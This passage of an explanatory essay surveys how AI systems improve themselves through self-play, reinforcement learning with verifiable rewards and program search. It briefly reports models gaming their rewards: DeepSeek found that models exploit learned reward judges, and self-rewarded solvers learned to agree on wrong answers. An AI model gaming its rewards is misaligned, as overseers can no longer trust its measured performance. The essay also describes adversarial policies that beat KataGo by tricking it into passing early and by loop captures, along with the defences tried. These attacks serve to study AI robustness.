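These results support both the mastery claim and the speed claim, although training took only hours partly because it used so many chips. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) cites roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours for a separate Go run that DeepMind reported in 2018. AlphaZero also needed far more practice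 than people do. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000 games, while AlphaZero played 44 million.

### What people contributed, and what stayed fixed

The training hours also don't include the earlier research that the program depended on. Tree search of this type dates from 2006, and the network design came from work on image recognition. DeepMind had also already built several versions of its Go programs. When Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared their new network with AlphaGo Lee's on the same data, one design change added over 600 Elo points, and using a single network to predict both moves and results added about another 600. People found both improvements, and they also gave the program the rules, a method of scoring, and the knowledge that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected.

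Later gains in learning efficiency also came from people. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, follows AlphaZero's method with many refinements. For example, it predicts who will own each point on the board, so it learns more from each game than it would from the win or loss alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo overtook two leading open-source programs after the equivalent of 513 days of computing on one V100 graphics chip, and that it learned several orders of magnitude more efficiently than earlier work.

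Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020, contributing more than 106 million games according to its training site. In August 2026 the run switched to transformers, the network design behind language models, because they were stronger for the same amount of computation. Self-play improved the player throughout, but the developers decided to change the design. AlphaZero's loss function, search formula and update rule stayed the same throughout its training, so neither program's self-improvement was recursive.

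### Hidden information and large action spaces

A chess move can be judged by the position it leads to, but the value of a poker move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100, the opponent must risk $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even when exactly one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often.

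In poker, simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies. A player whose opponent always folds learns to bluff constantly. The opponent then learns to call, the player stops bluffing, and the opponent goes back to folding. The player needs a balance that no opponent can exploit, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, approximated one with a method that adjusts its choices according to regret, meaning how much better each alternative would have done. It beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it made unusually large "overbets" that top players did not use at the time.

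The usual poker methods track every hand an opponent could hold, which becomes impractical when too much is hidden. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned Stratego through self-play, did not reach the level of the best humans in 2022 despite research that cost millions of dollars.

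Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) solved the problem with a Stratego program called Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Early in training, a strong penalty keeps the program's play close to random while it makes large updates. The penalty and the updates then shrink together, which damps the circling. A second network learns to predict the hidden pieces, so the program can search over likely arrangements during a game. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The main training run took one week on 16 H100 graphics chips, at about 1/500th of DeepNash's computing cost.

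Video games add another difficulty, because players act many times a second and may choose among thousands of actions. The first successful programs had more help than AlphaZero. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and reached the top "Grandmaster" league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 the same year without imitating human games. But its designers rewarded intermediate achievements as well as wins, scripted some decisions such as which items to buy, and restricted the choice of characters. Its training took ten months.

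| System | Game | Human games in training? | Main hand-built aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Two-player poker | No | A simplified version of the game that groups similar situations |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Yes | Limits on its rate of actions, and a league of specialised opponents |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | No | Intermediate rewards, scripted decisions, restricted characters |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | No | Separate networks for arranging and moving pieces |
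| Agent of Straka and colleagues | Generals.io | No | None in the reward, which is only win or loss |

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the last system in the table. Generals.io is a real-time game in which players spread armies across a partly hidden map and search for the enemy general. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics chips. It then ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial on the game's public ladder, and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io has much simpler rules than StarCraft, so the result does not show that AlphaStar could have done without human data. It does suggest that training an agent for a game with hidden information no longer requires an industrial budget, at least where a fast simulator exists. The Generals.io simulator runs at more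 than 40 million frames a second on a single chip.

### Games that depend on other people

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, playing a Nash equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, human or not. It gives no such protection when players have to cooperate. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Human players might agree that pointing out a red card means "play it", while copies of a program that train together might settle on the same hint meaning "discard your oldest card". Either convention works if everyone shares it, and the rules do not favour one over the other.

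Ataraxos also set new records in Hanabi for every number of players from two to five. But the standard benchmark measures how well copies of a program play together. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues found in 2020 that programs with excellent scores of this kind did much worse with human partners. They raised scores with people by training programs to avoid arbitrary conventions, such as treating one colour differently from another.

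Diplomacy raises the same problem among rivals. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and they need allies to do well. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program from scratch on a version without conversation. They found that its strategy was incompatible with that of programs that had learned from human games, and concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman performance. Later systems kept self-play close to human behaviour. Cicero, built in 2022 by the same company (by then called Meta), also learned to negotiate from human messages. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

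Hanabi and Diplomacy both have exact rules and agreed scoring. But self-play has no simulator of the human players, so it optimises performance with copies of itself. Clear rules and a clear objective are therefore not enough for mastery when the task includes working with humans. Human data can provide the missing information about human play, but the system then no longer learns entirely by itself.

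### Cycles and the spinning top

Self-play relies on the assumption that a program has improved if it can beat its former self. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always learns to beat its latest version will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the program never gets better. One remedy is to train against a mixture of all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture settles towards a third of each move, which no opponent can exploit. AlphaStar's league applied this idea on a large scale, with some members trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

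Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that most real games resemble a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill, where many distinct styles each beat some of the others, and it narrows towards perfect play. If the picture is right, self-play may cycle through strategies early on, but a large enough collection of opponents will get it past the wide part. Once a program is very strong, almost anything that beats it should be stronger still.

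AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress is consistent with this. But self-play tests a program only against strategies that the program itself plays. KataGo's training site bases its ratings on games between a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that the ratings may still be mildly inflated because all the opponents are versions of KataGo.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for a strategy that would beat KataGo without being good at Go. Their adversary learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search, but had no access to the network's parameters and had to follow the ordinary rules. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

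The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

This one found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a group of stones that forms a closed loop, surrounds the loop, and captures the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions that the program considers before each move. The adversary won:

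- all 1,048 games against KataGo without search;
- 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans;
- 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which in turn beats amateurs. This cycle is much larger than one would expect from the spinning-top picture.

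A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

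KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with such loops. KataGo soon defeated the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. KataGo's December 2023 network had received over twice as much of the special training. According to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, a new adversary still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. After the developers added the new positions to the training, another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

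The second defence was an arms race in which the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the attackers it had already faced, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A fresh attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much harder without removing the weakness.

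The third defence replaced KataGo's network design, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached top-human level with enough search, but lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary. This result makes it doubtful that KataGo's own switch to transformers in 2026 will solve the problem by itself, although its networks differ from the one tested.

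Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause of the failure. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so training does not correct it. People can teach a novice to protect a closed loop of stones, so the failure is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the game. Another training method, or far more adversarial training, might still work. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so finding attacks with less computing would also make better defences possible.

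These results refute the mastery claim only if "best" means safe against any opponent, rather than able to win most games against ordinary ones. The distinction also matters for interpreting newer results. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him, and found no reliable one. That is decent evidence of strength against human opponents, but a much weaker test than playing an adversary trained over thousands of chip-days.

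### How far ahead the programs are

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. KataGo gave him a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game after an unusual early move by KataGo upset his preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points, partly by following a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He won the third by 11.5 points.

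Shin's wins came from conventional play, not from the loop attack. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But the result suggests that the program's advantage is smaller than one might expect after ten years of further training and research. One reason may be that people improved too. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without a decade of practice with AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a human. Another may be that a program close to perfect play can gain few more points, however much it improves itself.

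### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, a possibility they called "foom". In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. As he understood it, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from different companies. AlphaGo Zero was trained without the centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. It was also simpler than its predecessors and came from one laboratory.

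Yudkowsky emphasized how quickly Go programs had improved. Within about two years, they had gone from never having seriously threatened a professional to being far better than all of them. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that humans had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", so he was not presenting the program as an example of recursive self-improvement. By "self-improvement" he meant a system redesigning itself, since AlphaGo Zero certainly improved through its own play.

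Hanson replied that the debate was about one system outperforming the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition. But most practical problems require complicated combinations of tools, in which many details together matter more than any single design. He therefore considered one more simple tool little evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. He thought the complexity of broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, would be more informative.

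Hanson was right that the speed of progress in Go cannot be carried over directly to the economy, because AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator and most economic tasks do not. Yudkowsky nevertheless had a point about design, because the same method mastered chess and shogi with almost no changes, which a collection of specialised components would not have done. Language models have since provided the kind of evidence Hanson asked for, and it is mixed. A fairly simple design handles a very wide range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But these models first had to learn from an enormous store of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero did without such accumulated knowledge.

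## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

Pretraining on human text produces a base model that can solve some problems in mathematics and programming, though unreliably. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then trains the model with the method used for games. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The program checks against an answer key or a test suite, which serves the same purpose as the rules in Go. Every game of Go has a winner, but the model may fail every attempt at a mathematics problem, which leaves no successful attempt to reinforce.

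### One training step

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed a widely used algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. It picks words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
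4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65. If seven were right, each would get only +0.38, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are right.

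The algorithm also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Each answer contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

to the quantity that training increases, where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a right answer contributes nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. Many versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

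In mathematics the checker usually compares only the final answer with the answer key, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with such rewards does not always produce reasoning that another model can check or that affects the answer, though it did produce calculations with both properties on some tasks, such as advanced geometry.

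### When every answer is wrong

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds on half its attempts will produce a mix of right and wrong answers in 99% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups are mixed, and at 0.01%, about one in 1,250. To learn from a question, the base model must therefore already answer it correctly some of the time.

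*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the model learned nothing after 156 steps on a task the base model never solved. It recommends stopping if the first groups of attempts contain no mixed results, switching to easier problems, and raising the difficulty as the model improves. Developers can also have the training program drop any question that the model always or never solves. Either way, someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty, which self-play does automatically in Go.

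### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the best-known early test of this method. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. At each training step, the model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

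DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers in mathematics, for code that passed tests, and for separating its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because it had found that large-scale training leads models to exploit such networks.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both results were well above the average human contestant's. The model's answers grew longer during training and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, which nobody had rewarded directly. People still adjusted the process, and accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum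 answer length.

These scores are now out of date, since by late 2026 language models had moved on from contest questions to proving new results in mathematics. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. Such systems also benefit from better base models, other kinds of training and scaffolds, so it's unclear from their results how much RLVR contributed. R1-Zero is still informative because its base model and training are both known.

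### More ability or more reliability?

A model that scores higher may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same problems more consistently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

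Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one on 30% of attempts and the other on 2%. Training raises the 30% to 90% but lowers the 2% to zero, so pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that a trained model could solve. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, instead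 raised the score at every k tested.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of six AIME problems that it rarely solved. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that RLVR changed models' answers but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

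One reply was that training had been too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on five kinds of problem. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, so that the model could move further from its starting point. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These figures measure success on a single attempt, so they don't test the claim by Yue and colleagues, which is about large k. ProRL, a related NVIDIA paper from 2025, tested that claim and reported that, after prolonged training, the model solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

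Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the decline to training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. From the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

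They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, although the model lost more problems than it gained. The researchers then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. GRPO would learn nothing from these, but their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 and does not cancel this against the group average. The model therefore learns to avoid the mistakes it has made. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Their final method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems that the model seldom or never solves. Its results on two mathematics tests were:

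| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The AIME improvement is only three problems, from 16 solved to 19 out of 30. On MATH-500 and two other tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. Failing 256 times is also weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 77% of the time. The experiments are stronger evidence that RLVR need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve than that it greatly widens it.

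Two other results support this reading. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. A small group of attempts can miss the rare correct approach, and training may settle on a wrong one before the right one appears. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) changes the penalty for drifting from the reference copy so that it applies when the model abandons any of the original solutions. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

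A teacher can further extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems near the limit of what each of five small models could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then applied GRPO. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result is good evidence that a few examples can make RLVR much more productive. But the new approaches came from the teacher, so the models did not improve by themselves.

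The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less clear on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13. It can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

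How much this dispute matters to the mastery claim depends on how people use the model. If a checker is available during use, it can pick out the one right answer among 256 attempts, and RLVR mainly saves the computation spent on the others. Someone who can make only one attempt gains much more from RLVR. On an unsolved problem, the approach that works may be one the model rarely tries, so a loss of variety could make a solution harder to find.

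These experiments can isolate causes because researchers start from the same base model and change one part of the training at a time. Most use models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero's base model had 671 billion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained on the same 7,500 or so problems 20 times, and acknowledge that the effect may differ in larger models or with more varied problems. A company that keeps adding new problems might see less overtraining. The small-model results show how RLVR can fail, but they don't establish a limit for frontier models.

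### Models that write their own problems

People still wrote or collected most of the problems in these experiments. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this dependence by having one model both propose and solve problems about short computer programs:

1. As proposer, the model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a different program, usually with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. It discards the problem if the program fails or gives two different outputs, and otherwise records the output.
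3. As solver, the model sees part of this record and must work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the solver's answers, and right answers earn a reward.
5. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, but earns nothing if s is 0 or 1.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right on a quarter of attempts, and nothing for an impossible one. This keeps problems difficult but solvable, much as an evenly matched chess opponent is difficult but possible to beat.

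The combined score on mathematics and programming tests rose by about 6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10 for one with 7 billion and 13 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model slightly outscored similar models that had trained on thousands of human-selected problems. On tests resembling the training problems, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

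"Zero data" refers only to this stage, since all these models had already learned from human text and code. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) start without any such data. One part of their system searches for programs whose output is useful training data, and a model learns to predict that output. With more computing power, the model's loss on several natural data sets fell predictably, though it had trained on none of them. This is a proof of concept and does not yet replace ordinary pretraining.

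Absolute Zero looks more recursive than ordinary RLVR because the model can learn to write better problems for itself. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of this by training the model to solve problems but not to propose them. The average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when the model was trained to do both, so learning to write better problems added only 1.4 points. The training algorithm stayed the same throughout.

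Without Python or another checker, the answers used for training are less reliable. R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains a questioner against a solver and treats the solver's most common answer, called a *pseudo-label*, as correct. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63%. The questioner is rewarded for finding questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and the most common answer is least reliable on those questions. Suppose the solver gets a question right on 30% of attempts but gives the same wrong answer on 40%. With enough attempts, that wrong answer becomes the most common one, and training reinforces it.

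A little outside information can reverse the decline. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model started with correct answers to the easiest 10% of the problems, then moved on to harder ones with pseudo-labels, which became more accurate over three rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduced R-Few, a successor to R-Zero that gives the questioner some human examples and keeps only problems of medium difficulty.

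Checking the problems may matter as much as checking the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the problem filter and the reward separately in a task where models predict a program's output. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Accuracy fell below 1% without the filter under every reward they tried.

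The collapse had two causes. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Solvers that had to match the true output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, which left them no stable answer to learn. In a simpler programming language that rules out such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter. Gradual failures were also hard to notice. When 5% of bad programs got past the filter, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test scores held up until a much larger share got through.

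Stable runs can still level off. Pu and colleagues found a ceiling even with the filter in place, and attribute it to the proposer's limited ability to produce new problems. Other systems have not reached a ceiling. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the approach to questions about images, and its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, though five rounds are too few to tell whether the gains will last. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching for information, and reports results that match or exceed those of training on human-selected questions. These results suggest that the ceiling depends on the system and the task.

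### Writing, advice and judgement

Karpathy argues that progress on a task without a verifier has to come from imitation or from skills learned on tasks that have one. Skills do carry over between checkable tasks. Absolute Zero trained one model only on programming problems, yet its average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Models that had trained on human-selected programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, so the amount of transfer depends heavily on the training.

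R1-Zero did well in mathematics and programming but poorly at writing and answering general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. Some of this weakness could be because it skipped the usual training on examples of helpful answers. To test more fairly whether RLVR improves writing, researchers could give two copies of a model the usual training on helpful answers, apply RLVR to only one, and have people compare their essays and advice without knowing which copy wrote them.

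Some improvements in writing are limited to what a program can check. One task in *Scaling Up RL* was to write a three-paragraph essay on machine learning. A program can count the paragraphs but not judge the essay's quality, so the model's 18.1% gain at following instructions is not evidence that it wrote better.

For the final version of R1, DeepSeek used a model judge to supply the missing reward. It trained the judge on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another model chose the better answer in each pair. That model compared each pair four times in random order, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the judge would not learn to prefer longer ones. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

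The survey by Chen and colleagues cites work in which language-model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. A consistent preference for long answers, or for the judge's own style, would do more harm than random disagreements, because the model being trained would learn to satisfy it. The survey also describes a study in which models revised drafts of literary translations. The revisions improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original, and moved the text towards wording the revising model would have chosen. The study involved no training, but training a model on its own judgments could be expected to have a similar effect.

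Rubrics replace one overall verdict with a list of narrower questions. For a letter advising a tenant who faces eviction, the criteria might be that it gives the correct deadline, explains the tenant's options, avoids inventing laws and recommends a next step. If a judge finds that the letter meets three of the four, the reward is 0.75. Each question is easier to answer than whether the advice is good, and a person can inspect the marks. Chen and colleagues describe systems that write their own rubrics and report that these rubrics are getting closer to those written by experts. But a letter could meet all four criteria and still advise the tenant to fight a case that would be better settled. A rubric can reward good judgement about when to settle only if its author, human or machine, can recognise it.

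## Automated search on open problems in mathematics and computing

Problems used for RLVR usually have known answers. Open problems don't, but a computer can often still check a proposed solution. For example, it can confirm that a set of points has a required property without knowing whether a larger set exists. If a system finds a larger set than anyone before it, it has beaten the best human result, so these problems directly test the mastery claim.

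### Programs that search for programs

A *cap set* is a set of points, in a grid whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no three points in a line. (A line may leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other.) In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, so there are about 10^1975 possible sets, but a computer can check almost instantly whether a given one is a cap set.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied a system called FunSearch to this problem. Google DeepMind (2023) described its results as the first discoveries that anyone had made on open mathematical problems with language models. The search works as follows:

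1. People write a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. They leave open only the function that sets the priorities.
2. A language model sees some of the best priority functions so far and writes a new one.
3. An evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set.
4. The system keeps functions that score well and shows some of them to the model in later rounds.

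The fixed part of the program always produces a valid cap set, so a bad suggestion wastes only a little computing time. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496. Only the collection of programs improved, while the language model's parameters stayed the same.

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, May 2025) extends FunSearch's method from single functions to whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines of code, compared with up to 20 for FunSearch, and needs only thousands of language model samples instead of millions. AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger models, whereas FunSearch used a small one and did no better with a larger one.

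AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computation in AI. The school method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* reports a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, along with records for 13 other cases. Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can split a large matrix into blocks and apply the method again to each smaller block. For matrices with about a million rows, this takes ten levels of splitting and saves about 19% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method. Other methods were already faster in theory for extremely large matrices, but they are not practical.

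Google DeepMind also reported two gains in its own operations. A rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one routine in the training code for Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of training time, so even eliminating it would save only about 5%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the saving helps to train models for its successors, but even ten successive 1% cuts would shorten training by less than 10%.

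### The 67-problem trial

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the Fields medallist Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in several areas of mathematics and reported both its successes and its failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Matching was sometimes the best possible result, because mathematicians had already solved some of the problems.

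In most runs, the evolving program searched for an object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than constructing one directly. A call to a language model is slow, but the search program it writes can try millions of candidates. Each new program started from the best object so far and was scored on improving it. Programs that searched broadly tended to do well early on, and those that made fine adjustments later.

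Georgiev and colleagues call this a new form of recursion because the system optimises the optimisation process. The recursion is limited. Showing the language model better search programs may help it write the next one, but the model and the selection rule do not change, and a run on a new problem starts again from a simple program.

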